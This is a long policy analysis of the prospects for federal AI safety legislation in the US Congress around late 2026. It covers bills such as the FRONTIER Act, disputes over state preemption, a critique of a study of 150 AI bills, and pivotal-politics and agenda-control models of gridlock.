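In October Anthropic confirmed it was circulating a draft bill on Capitol Hill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the draft's threshold for blocking a model is close to the FRONTIER Act's, but that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to order the suspension. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the House bill. It too would override some state laws. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had meanwhile drafted a bill on catastrophic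 risk with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, according to The News International. Having the majority leader as a drafter is a better sign than most bills have, though Thune's party lost the Senate a few weeks later.

After the November elections, Trahan reworked the FRONTIER Act, turning the preemption ceiling into a floor. According to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also widen the incident-reporting rules. Developers would have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build their own successors with little human involvement, and submit it to audits. Trahan may advance the bill without Obernolte. That would make sense for a party about to control both chambers, but the bill would lose its best-known Republican sponsor, and cloture will still require Republican votes.

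Two bipartisan efforts began in the same month. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA) released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. An outline commits its sponsors to less than a bill does, because nobody can vote on it or test its wording.

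The House passed its version of the fiscal year 2027 defense authorization 219–206 on July 22. Eight days earlier, a cloture vote to begin debate on the Senate's version failed 50–46. Schumer said he objected to the Iran war and the bill's overall cost, so AI had no part in the delay. The House bill includes a program for reporting AI incidents, but only within the Defense Department (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

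At the start of December, members were still circulating chip-export provisions for the final defense bill, and both Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding some. The strongest would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Such a ban would be a substantial AI law, but it would restrict the companies that sell and rent out chips and would not regulate how frontier developers test their models.

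### A study of 150 bills

Khan, Rushdi and Akengin collected 150 AI bills introduced in Congress between 2017 and August 2025 and recorded where each one ended up.

| Endpoint | Bills | Share of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled in committee | 89 | 59.3% |
| No action after introduction | 26 | 17.3% |
| Expired without action | 14 | 9.3% |
| Left on a calendar | 13 | 8.7% |
| Passed | 3 | 2.0% |
| Declined | 1 | 0.7% |
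| Unaccounted for | 4 | 2.7% |

The last row is there because the published endpoints add up to only 146 of the 150 bills. The study defines its headline figure, the "action rate", as the bills that passed or were declined, divided by all the bills proposed. That is 4 out of 150, or 2.7%, but both the poster and the abstract, *From Proposals to Enactment*, give 4.23%. No whole number of bills out of 150 comes to 4.23%, so the calculation probably used some other set of bills.

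AI bills may not do unusually badly, although the study concludes that they do by comparing their 4.23% with 6.25% for bills in general. Fewer than 300 of the more than 15,000 bills introduced in the Congress of 2023–24 became law, which is under 2%, and three out of 150 AI bills is about the same rate. An AI bill's chances look poor mainly because almost every bill's chances are poor, so someone estimating the odds of an AI law should start from the rate for all bills.

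Counting bills also misses some successes and some bills that could still pass. The National AI Initiative Act began as a separate House bill that never became law under its own number, but Congress enacted its text as part of the defense authorization. Bills introduced in 2025 had until January 2027 to pass, so those the study recorded as stalled in August 2025 were censored cases, meaning observation ended before their outcomes were known.

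The study then looked for features that predict stalling, using a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of an outcome. A penalty shrank the estimates toward zero to limit overfitting. The 12 features were eight subject categories, the chamber, the sponsor's party, whether the bill was bipartisan, and the number of sponsors. Only the number of sponsors was significant (p = 0.027), and, surprisingly, bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall.

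That result is probably not reliable. If none of the 12 features had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 28% chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.027 or lower. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which would raise this one to about 0.32. The poster mentions the correction, but its p-values look uncorrected. The highest is 0.83, which would have been 0.07 before correction. All 12 features would then have been significant or close to it, which is hard to believe with 150 bills.

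Other research suggests the opposite, that more cosponsors help a bill if they have any effect. *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (Pereira, Preti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes cosponsorship from 1973 to 2025 and cites earlier work finding that the number of cosponsors matters mainly for whether a committee considers a bill at all. Popular bills might also seem to stall more just because of how bills are categorized, if a bill with one sponsor and no activity goes under "no action" and a popular bill that dies after some committee work goes under "stalled".

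*The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, a larger follow-up by the same team (Khan, Akengin and colleagues), analyzes 1,419 state bills and finds two separate hurdles. Referral to a specialist committee is the main barrier to a floor vote, and support from both parties decides whether a bill is enacted. It is reasonable to expect something similar in Congress, but only three of 150 federal bills succeeded, which is too few to test it.

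Congress.gov shows where an AI bill stalled, but not whether it stalled because members disagreed, lacked time or knowledge, or had leaders who preferred to do nothing. Floor votes would help to tell these causes apart, but there have been very few. The 99–1 vote was about stopping state laws, and the 409–2 vote was about intimate images. "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet," Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September 2026. Estimates of how members would vote on duties for frontier developers therefore have to rely on other evidence.

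## Counting the votes an AI bill needs

Even without floor votes to go by, a forecaster can work out whose support a bill would need by ranking the 100 senators from most to least willing to vote for it. Ending debate through cloture takes 60 votes, so it depends on the sixtieth senator in the ranking. That senator is the pivotal member, the lawmaker whose vote decides whether supporters reach a threshold. The bill has to be acceptable to the pivotal member, and the views of the 40 senators ranked lower hardly matter.

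Keith Krehbiel, a political scientist at Stanford, built a theory of Congress on this idea. He stated it formally in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (1996) and concluded that supermajority rules produce gridlock whether one party controls the government or two share control. He then tested the theory on postwar laws in his book *Pivotal Politics* (1998).

### Lawmakers on a line

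The theory assumes that members are deciding a single question, such as how high the minimum wage should be. Each has a preferred answer and votes for whichever option is closer to it, so we can place everyone on one line. *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Magazinnik, 2020), describes the steps in order. The median member, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, proposes a bill or keeps the status quo. The filibuster pivot, the senator whose vote would complete a three-fifths majority, decides whether to allow cloture. The president signs or vetoes the bill, and after a veto Congress can try to override with a two-thirds vote. Members can foresee the later steps, so nobody gains by proposing a bill that would fail at one of them.

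In *Revolving Gridlock*, David Brady and Craig Volden examine the 1989 effort to raise the minimum wage, which had stood at $3.35 for eight years. President George H. W. Bush opposed a large increase, so its supporters had to win over the member whose vote would complete the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. Brady and Volden put that member's ideal wage at $4.00.

```
$3.35             $4.00             $4.65
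  |-----------------|-----------------|
status quo      veto pivot's      highest wage the
                ideal wage        veto pivot accepts
```

A wage of $4.65 is as far above this member's ideal as $3.35 is below it, so Congress could pass anything between $4.00 and $4.65. It passed $4.55, but Bush, who had offered $4.25, vetoed the bill, and the veto held. Under the model, the pivotal member should have preferred $4.55 to $3.35, but Bush's offer had changed the alternative. Members who sustained the veto could expect $4.25, which Congress then settled for. A president can therefore pull pivotal members away from a strong bill by offering a weak one, and Trump could use voluntary audits in the same way.

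The same book gives an example of a minimum wage that Congress cannot change. Suppose the wage is $4.25, 41 senators want $4.00 or less, and another 41 want $5.00 or more. The first group can filibuster any increase and the second can filibuster any cut, so the wage stays where it is. It lies in the gridlock interval, the range of existing policies that no bill can change because any change would lose a vote it needs to pass.

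A bill can fail without an actual filibuster or veto. Brady and Volden note that leaders would usually rather drop a doomed bill than spend time losing on it. The lack of floor votes on AI could therefore mean that the bills don't have enough support to pass, or that leaders aren't interested in them.

### The same line for AI

Suppose we score federal rules for frontier developers from 0 (no duties) to 10 (no model may be released without a government license), and number the senators from 1, who wants the strictest rules, to 100, who wants the loosest. The preferred scores below are invented. In this example, the president opposes strict rules.

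```
0     1     2     3     4     5     6     7     8     9     10
            [== gridlock interval ==]
            67th  60th        51st  41st
```

Tightening the rules over a veto takes 67 votes, so one end of the interval is 2, the preference of the 67th senator. Loosening them takes 60 votes, counted from the other side of the Senate, so the other end is 6, the preference of the 41st senator. If the president were more moderate than the 67th senator, the president's preference would set the first end instead.

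If the status quo is 0, the 67th senator, who prefers 2, would accept anything up to just under 4. A bill at 3.9 could therefore become law over the president's veto, even though most senators would have liked 5. If the status quo is instead a weak disclosure law that scores 2.5, the 67th senator already finds it slightly too strict and will sustain a veto of anything stronger. The 41 senators who want 6 or more will filibuster any attempt to weaken it, so the law stays at 2.5, although 51 senators want it to be at least twice as strict.

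So a weak law can be harder to strengthen than no law at all. Magazinnik makes the general point that a more extreme status quo allows a bigger change. Someone who wants an enforced safety duty has reason to worry about accepting a disclosure law first. But disclosure might reveal dangers that change what the pivotal senators want, which the model leaves out because it treats their preferences as fixed.

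The model also makes the absence of a law harder to explain. If the status quo is 0, some modest bill should be able to pass unless the pivotal members want almost no regulation. The status quo may no longer be 0, because three large states regulate frontier developers and the administration has improvised its own controls. Members may also disagree about something besides strictness, or leaders may be keeping bills from a vote.

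Brady and Volden describe three kinds of shock that can move a policy out of the interval: an election replaces the pivotal members, members change their minds, or the status quo drifts. Inflation cut the minimum wage's purchasing power by about a quarter during the 1980s, until even moderates wanted to raise it. AI policy drifts similarly, because doing nothing becomes riskier as models become more capable. But state law is also changing in a way that makes a federal override harder. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," said Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

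### The seats in January 2027

A recount in Minnesota gave Democrats their 260th House seat on December 3, and with it the largest majority for either party in more than 30 years (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Two Louisiana districts hold runoffs on December 12, and Republicans are favored in both (CNA, *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*). Democrats now need 30 House Republicans to override a veto, one fewer than after the late-November counts.

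The table compares this with the Congress elected in 2024, when Democrats won 215 House seats and 47 in the Senate. The comparison assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| Vote | Republicans needed, Congress elected in 2024 | Republicans needed from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| House passage | 3 | none |
| Senate cloture | 13 | 4 |
| Senate veto override | 20 | 11 |
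| House veto override | 75 | 30 |

The election moved every pivot toward members who are friendlier to regulation, but a veto is still very hard to override. The Senate is the harder chamber, because an override needs 11 Republican senators, a quarter of the Republicans there, and 30 Republican representatives, about a sixth of those in the House. Cloture takes three-fifths of all senators, while an override takes two-thirds of those voting, so the absence of a Republican opponent makes an override easier but doesn't help cloture. If the House passes an AI bill under suspension of the rules, which also takes two-thirds of those voting, that will be an early sign that it could override a veto of the same bill.

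Trump said in November that Democrats would keep sending bills and he would keep vetoing them for the two years and one month he has left, according to *Τραμπ*, a Greek news report from myportal.gr. His vetoes make the Senate's fight over the filibuster less important. Democrats have enough seats to change the rule by themselves but disagree about whether to do it, according to Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (2026). Even a sweeping change could be ineffective until 2029 because of the veto, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026). In Krehbiel's terms, ending the filibuster would move the cloture pivot but not the veto pivot, which is further out. It would help only a bill that Trump would sign and fewer than four Republican senators would support, and there can't be many of those.

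The New Republic's opinion piece *Why I'm Nervous as Hell* argues that Democrats will almost never find four Republican votes. Three Republicans might cross over on a given bill, perhaps Ted Budd, Ashley Moody and Lisa Murkowski, but whoever supplied the sixtieth vote would face a well-financed primary challenge. Democrats could need five Republicans if John Fetterman, an unpredictable Democrat, voted no. Krehbiel's model leaves out the possibility that a senator might like a bill and still refuse to hand the other party a victory.

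The argument is probably too pessimistic for AI, where Republicans have their own reasons to act. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who sponsored a state bill on frontier developers, later unseated a state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Other issues may have decided this single state race, but it shows that a Republican can sponsor AI regulation and still win a primary.

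### Wanting a federal law and rejecting every one

Members disagree about how strict federal rules should be and about whether those rules should replace state law. A member's position on one question doesn't determine their position on the other. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants one standard in all 50 states.

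The next table shows how this can block a law that most members want. In it, 100 hypothetical senators choose between a federal law that sets a floor under state rules, one that sets a ceiling on them, and no federal law.

| Senators | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 who put state powers first | Floor | No law | Ceiling |
| 36 who put a uniform standard first | Ceiling | No law | Floor |
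| 22 who oppose federal rules | No law | Ceiling | Floor |

Seventy-eight senators want a federal law, but the floor bill fails 42 to 58 and the ceiling bill fails 36 to 64. Neither gets a simple majority, so abolishing the filibuster would not help. A forecaster who counted the senators who say they support "federal AI rules" would have wrongly expected a law to pass. The Senate deadlocked over human cloning in the same way. Nearly everyone wanted to ban cloning babies, but senators split over whether to ban cloning for research too.

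In the next Senate the floor bill would do better than this, because most of the 56 Democrats would probably vote for it. It would still need Republican votes, and Trahan's switch to a floor in the FRONTIER Act has made those harder to get. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that in July the sponsors had promised uniform national standards, so a Republican who joined for uniformity has lost the main reason to stay. Even the original version did not win over CCIA. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that CCIA was not among the nine organizations Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

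The president's position is hard to read for the same reason. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Trump's advisers may reject such duties altogether, or only when a state imposes them. In the federal framework they published a month later, they called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026), which suggests that they dislike both strict rules and state rules. Trump has since endorsed independent audits, so he might sign a moderate bill with a ceiling, but he has much less reason to sign a floor bill.

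A second question also creates room for a trade. Industry wants uniformity and might accept stricter duties to get it. Two positions voiced at a panel in December were closer than the slogans about preemption suggest. Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim was a harmonized national approach. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, answered that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, as Keith reported. Courts could then settle the remaining direct conflicts between federal and state law.

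Suppose sponsors offered strict duties together with a ceiling that covered only catastrophic risk. If all 36 uniformity senators in the table and 30 of the 42 who defend state powers preferred this to no law, the bill would have 66 votes. That is enough for cloture but one short of overriding a veto, though a president who wanted uniformity might not veto it. Such a bargain can also draw opposition from both sides. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

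### Veto players

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis extended this kind of reasoning to any political system. A veto player is a person or body that must, by law, agree to a change in policy. In the United States, the veto players are the House, the Senate and the president. A British government with a solid majority needs little agreement from outside its own party. Tsebelis predicted that policy changes less when a country has more veto players and when their preferences differ more, because fewer proposals can then satisfy them all. In an earlier test in 15 Western European countries from 1981 to 1991, governments whose parties were further apart passed fewer significant labor laws.

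Counting veto players is therefore not enough. Adding one whose preferences lie between those of the existing players changes nothing, because any proposal that satisfies both extremes will also satisfy the one in the middle. So the sixtieth senator matters much more when the president supports a bill than when he opposes it. If Trump opposes a bill more strongly than that senator does, its sponsors have to satisfy Trump or override his veto.

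From January, a Democratic House and Senate will face a Republican president, so the number of veto players will stay the same but the distance between them will grow. Tsebelis's theory implies fewer laws overall. It may be a poor guide for AI, because a smaller distance makes change possible only if somebody wants it. The veto players of 2025 and 2026 were closer together, but several of them did not want binding rules on developers.

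### How the theories have fared

Krehbiel's best evidence is the size of winning coalitions. Most laws pass with large bipartisan majorities, as we would expect if sponsors had to win over the filibuster or veto pivot. If the majority party ran Congress, winning coalitions would be about as large as that party, and if the median member ran it, they would be just over half the chamber. The evidence doesn't prove the theory, because many laws are popular or trivial and would pass by wide margins under any rules.

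The claim that divided government makes little difference is more disputed. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) counted 267 important laws passed between 1946 and 1990 and found nearly as many per Congress under divided control (about 12) as under one party (about 13). Sarah Binder replied that a count of laws ignores the bills that failed. She measured failures as a share of the issues that newspapers were asking Congress to address, and found that divided government increased gridlock, although conflict inside Congress, such as disagreement between the House and Senate, seemed to matter even more.

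*The Legislative Impact of Divided Government*, by Edwards, Barrett and Peake, also covers failed bills. It examines important bills that Congress seriously considered, and finds that under divided government presidents opposed such bills more often and far more of them failed. This method and Binder's are better than Mayhew's for forecasting an AI law. A forecaster needs to know the chance that a serious bill fails, and Mayhew's totals of enacted laws could stay level even if that chance rose.

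James Curry and Frances Lee's *The Limits of Party* (2020) tracked majority parties' declared priorities from 1985 to 2018. Majorities passed something on roughly half of these and got most of what they wanted on only about a fifth. Their successes usually had substantial support from the minority, so polarization had not made party-line lawmaking the norm. The one-half rate applies to an AI bill only if party leaders have already made the issue a priority, and the laws that passed were often diluted.

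Most of these studies also locate members and pivots by their recorded votes, which is a problem because leaders rarely allow votes on bills they expect to lose. Gridlock therefore affects the votes used to measure it. A statistical test designed to address this problem found little support for the veto pivot, or for the rival theory that party leaders act as gatekeepers. The filibuster pivot explains little about lawmaking before the 1970s, when filibusters were rarer. It is more plausible today, because contested bills now routinely need to win a cloture vote.

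### Finding the pivotal members on AI

Magazinnik writes that Krehbiel's model could fail because it assumes a single dimension of ideology, no parties, no interest groups or side payments, and free amendment on the floor. AI strains all of these assumptions. Assuming a single dimension causes the most error in a vote count, because forecasters usually rank members from left to right by their past votes, and that ranking poorly predicts who will support AI rules.

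For most Democratic bills, a forecaster would look for Republican votes among moderates such as Murkowski. On AI, however, Hawley sponsored the bill for mandatory government testing, and Cruz, one of the most conservative senators, was drafting a bill on catastrophic risk with Thune. Those three would supply most of the four Republican votes needed. But they support different bills, and helping to write one AI bill does not commit a senator to voting for another. Cruz also spent 2025 trying to block state AI laws, so it would be hard to persuade him to support Trahan's floor.

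The House is further from its target. At least five House Republicans have put their names to an AI safety bill or outline this year: Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Houchin on the FRONTIER Act, Moran on the AI Kill Switch Act, and Maloy on the SAFE AI outline. Even if all five return in January and agree on one text, an override would need 25 more.

Democrats don't all vote together either. Lieu rejected the draft that Trahan wrote with Obernolte, and Gregory Wawro, a political scientist at Columbia, told Greene that Democrats don't necessarily vote "in lockstep". Each Democrat who defects adds one to the number of Republicans needed for cloture or an override. If three Democratic senators opposed a bill as too weak, it would need seven Republicans for cloture, and changes made to attract those seven could lose the votes of more Democrats.

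A useful count therefore starts from a specific bill and goes through members one at a time. Sponsoring that bill is the strongest evidence of support, followed by a vote on a similar bill, and then by a public statement on both the duties it imposes and its treatment of state law. Statements that AI "needs guardrails" should count for almost nothing. Members who have said nothing go in a separate column, which for now would include most Republicans in both chambers.

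## Following a bill through committees and floor time

A bill can have the votes it needs and still die because nobody schedules a vote on it. On December 1, 2026, the House voted 419–4 for a bill to compel the release of more records on the late financier Jeffrey Epstein. Its supporters first had to get around Speaker Johnson's control of the floor, according to WFTV's *House passes bill to compel the release of more Epstein records*. The usual way to do that is a discharge petition, which brings a bill to the floor if 218 members sign the petition. Few members of the majority will sign one, because signing defies their own leaders.

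### How leaders keep a bill off the floor

The best-known theory of this power is in *Setting the Agenda* (2005), by the political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, which compares the majority party to a cartel. Party members give the Speaker and the committee chairs control of the schedule, and in return those leaders hold back bills that most of the party would oppose. A public split hurts the party's reputation with voters, so leaders would rather hold no vote than pass a bill over their own members' objections.

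On the same 0-to-10 scale of strictness, again with invented numbers, the median House member wants 5, the median Republican wants 2, and current law is at 1. If a bill reached the floor and members could amend it freely, they would move it to 5. That is three points from what the median Republican wants, while current law is one point away, so a Republican Speaker blocks the bill even though most of the House would pass it. If Democrats take the majority in January, and the median Democrat wants 7 and the median House member wants 6, a Democratic Speaker would schedule the bill, because members would move it to 6, which is much closer to 7 than current law is.

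Democratic leaders will also have bills they want to keep from a vote. The original FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding to the federal rules, might attract enough Republicans and moderate Democrats to pass the new House. But Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, would reject any bill that bars states from exceeding federal standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If most Democrats agree with him, the original act will probably never get a vote.

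Cox and McCubbins tested the theory by counting how often the House passes a bill that most of the majority party votes against. This happens rarely, and far less often than the House passes bills that most of the minority party votes against. Krehbiel replied that a model without party leaders predicts much the same pattern. The Epstein bill doesn't fit the theory neatly, since a bill with four opponents hardly splits a party. Some members who voted for it may still have preferred to avoid the vote.

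Chairs use the same power in committee. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills, most of them unanimously. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned an amendment on how data centers affect nearby communities. "The majority threatened to pull the bill if I even offered this amendment," she said, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, replied that members should not assume the committee will consider an amendment just because they offer it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained in a statement that Republicans had also voted down or barred proposals on young people's exposure to AI and on community colleges. A 29–0 committee vote is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the chair had already kept some disagreements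 from coming to a vote.

### How scarce floor time is

Leaders often blame the calendar, and the House was away for much of the fall. On September 16, 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Johnson signaled the same day that the recess would go ahead (Stan 2026, *Action, not vacation*). Members returned in November with a few weeks to finish the year's remaining work. They also had to pass a funding bill, because the government's money runs out after December 11.

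But the House can pass many small bills quickly under suspension of the rules. In the week of November 9 it passed six bills on nuclear energy, two of them by 397–2 and 394–3 (Keith, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*, 2026). On November 30 its suspension list had at least ten bills, including one on professional boxing (Newsroom America, *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills*, 2026). An AI research bill that a committee approved unanimously would seem to belong on such a list.

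Leaders also made room for a large and contested bill. In September, senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up federal permits for energy and construction projects. The House passed it 249–176 on December 1 with 46 Democratic votes, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, protested that the House was acting without its usual hearings and markups, according to Neenan's *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote* (2026). The House passed the Senate's text unchanged, so the chambers did not have to negotiate further.

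Floor time is scarcer in the Senate, where one objection can delay a bill by days. The permitting bill still got through cloture and final passage there in November. Lack of time explains why a bill without a powerful sponsor stalls, but it's a poor explanation when leaders want the bill.

The deadline at the end of each Congress is much less flexible. The House Science Committee approved nine AI bills in September 2024, according to Axios (2024). One, the CREATE AI Act, would make permanent a pilot program that gives researchers computing power and data. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and its sponsors reintroduced it in March 2025. The committee approved it again, 29–0, fifteen months later. It will lapse again on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

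### What happened to the 269-page draft

The Great American AI Act shows how committee jurisdiction shapes a bill before anyone votes on it. In April 2026 Obernolte and Lieu introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which packaged more than 20 earlier proposals. In June Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees because it covered research funding, cybersecurity, schools, workforce programs and the largest AI models.

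When several committees receive a bill, each handles the parts within its jurisdiction, and any of them can hold the bill up unless the Speaker sets a deadline. Another proposal to override state AI laws, described in Plural Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), went to twelve committees in September 2025. Its only movement in the next three months was a referral to a subcommittee.

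So the lawmakers behind the draft split it up. The part that sets up a federal center for evaluating AI became the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which went only to the Science Committee. The committee approved the bill a week after its introduction. The House referred the FRONTIER Act, which contains the binding duties, to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

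Accounts conflict on how many pieces of the draft cleared committee. Saxena reported that the draft became 11 bills, all of which cleared the Science Committee in July. The committee's own list, House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, has ten, and the markup was on June 25. Saxena may have counted the FRONTIER Act as the eleventh, but it had not had a hearing by mid-September. Not all ten bills came from the draft, since the CREATE AI Act was more than a year older.

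The ten bills require almost nothing of AI companies. According to House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, they set up voluntary guidelines, fellowships, a voluntary program for reporting flaws and a pilot for documenting models. The AI Security and Innovation Act bars the new center from regulating or enforcing anything. All ten would be grade 1 laws. Splitting the draft therefore let the easy parts advance and left the hard part without the research money and training programs that might have won it votes.

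Even the easy parts were not fully settled. The bill for the center would authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying the sponsors would have a better idea of the right amount once the bill was ready for the floor.

None of the pieces had reached the floor by September 17. Obernolte said they could be recombined into one bill for a floor vote in December. On November 24 Vedomosti, a Russian newspaper, reported that Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer bill before the Democrats take over. By then Trahan had published a summary of a different version, in which federal rules would be a minimum. Lofgren, who is in line to chair the Science Committee, said in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* that members were still trying to finish the ten bills in 2026 and would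 otherwise hope to take them up in 2027.

The December plan is procedurally possible. The permitting bill shows that the Rules Committee can send a long text to the floor without House markups when the Speaker wants it there. But the sponsors no longer agree on what the text should do to state law. Trahan also gains by waiting until Democrats control the schedule, so she seems to have little reason to accept Obernolte's version now.

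### The dispute over an AI committee

Some members want to solve the jurisdiction problem by giving AI its own committee. Luján had called for a Senate select committee, a temporary panel for one subject, and in September Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Thune and Schumer to create one at the start of the next Congress (Ruben Gallego's office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer, who defeated Van Hollen's challenge for the Democratic leadership on December 1, has taken no public position on the idea.

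In the House, Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select panel. In November Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. Whoever those leaders are, Lofgren's committee and Energy and Commerce, where Frank Pallone of New Jersey is the senior Democrat, have something to lose because they hold most of the AI bills now. A chair who gives up AI gives up the power to hold hearings on it, issue subpoenas and choose which bills get a vote. Lofgren and Pallone are also ex officio co-chairs of the House Democrats' own AI commission, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025).

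The objection is partly self-interested, but members of the standing committees also know the agencies that would enforce a law, and a new panel needs months to hire staff. Still, standing committees have a poor record on AI legislation. In 2024 Schumer gathered the Senate chairs and urged them to report out AI bills (Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*), but no binding rules for frontier developers followed.

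Earlier select committees suggest that their formal powers matter a great deal.

| House select committee | Could it send bills to the floor? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security (2002) | Yes, after standing committees sent recommendations | The Homeland Security Act became law within six months |
| Energy Independence and Global Warming (2007–2011) | No | The House passed a climate bill from a standing committee, and it died in the Senate |
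| Climate Crisis (2019–2023) | No | A long set of recommendations; Congress enacted large climate subsidies in 2022 through reconciliation |
| Chinese Communist Party (from 2023) | No | Its leaders wrote the 2024 law forcing the sale of TikTok |

The homeland security panel is the best precedent for supporters, but it had unusual advantages. Its job was to assemble one bill that the president and the leaders of both parties wanted after the September 11 attacks. A successor panel became a permanent committee in 2005, but the chairs of other committees kept much of their authority. The 9/11 Commission found that the new department's leaders appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees.

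The House select committee on China has no power over bills, but it can still influence legislation. Its chairman and senior Democrat introduced the TikTok bill in March 2024, and Energy and Commerce approved it 50–0 two days later. The House passed it the following week, and Congress enacted a revised version in April by attaching it to a foreign aid package. The select committee supplied the bill and the publicity, but it needed a cooperative standing committee and a must-pass package to which the bill could be attached. In December 2026, the Foreign Affairs Committee led the questioning of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with the select committee again in a supporting role, according to The Daily Beast's *Republicans Accused of Plot to Bury Sex-Mad CEO Spy Scandal*.

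An AI select committee that could only investigate would add a source of ideas without removing any veto points. One that could report bills might speed up a law, which is why committee chairs would fight it hardest. House Democrats will have to settle the matter in the rules package that the House adopts when it convenes in January (National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026)).

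### Ways around the bottleneck

Attaching AI measures to the defense authorization bill has the best record of getting them passed. The defense bill carried the National AI Initiative Act, and last year's passed the House 312–112, according to PSW. The law firm Crowell & Moring expected that Congress might restrict chip exports in the lame-duck session, between an election and the start of the new Congress. The proposed text in circulation came from at least four chip bills.

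Leaders' support gives those provisions a better chance than most, but the same route failed for a chip measure a year earlier. In 2025 the Senate put the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, into its version of the defense bill, and negotiators left it out of the final text, along with preemption. A measure attached to a must-pass bill doesn't need its own floor time, but a handful of senior negotiators still have to want it, and the committee with jurisdiction usually has to consent. Spending bills have the same limit, though a rider that gets in can last. Congress has renewed the 2015 rider on embryo editing every year.

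A fast-track procedure is a law or rule that guarantees a vote, or makes a policy take effect unless Congress stops it. Congress used one to close military bases. Members could all agree that the country had too many bases and still fight to keep the ones in their own states or districts. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list that the president had to accept or reject as a whole, and the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against them. Congress never passed one, and in 2005 the House rejected one 324–85.

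For trade agreements, Congress promised a vote within a fixed period, with no amendments and no filibuster. It approved nearly every agreement that presidents submitted this way. But the promise was only a rule of each chamber, and in 2008 the House voted to suspend the deadline for an agreement with Colombia, which Congress did not approve until 2011.

Neither procedure is much help in passing a first AI law, because Congress would have to pass a statute to create either one, and that statute would need the same 60 senators. Fast track also works best when members share a goal and only want exceptions for themselves, but on AI they disagree about the goal. Fast track would be more useful after a first law passes. That law could, for instance, let a commission lower the computing threshold for frontier models unless Congress objected. This would fix a weakness in the FRONTIER Act, which lets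 officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

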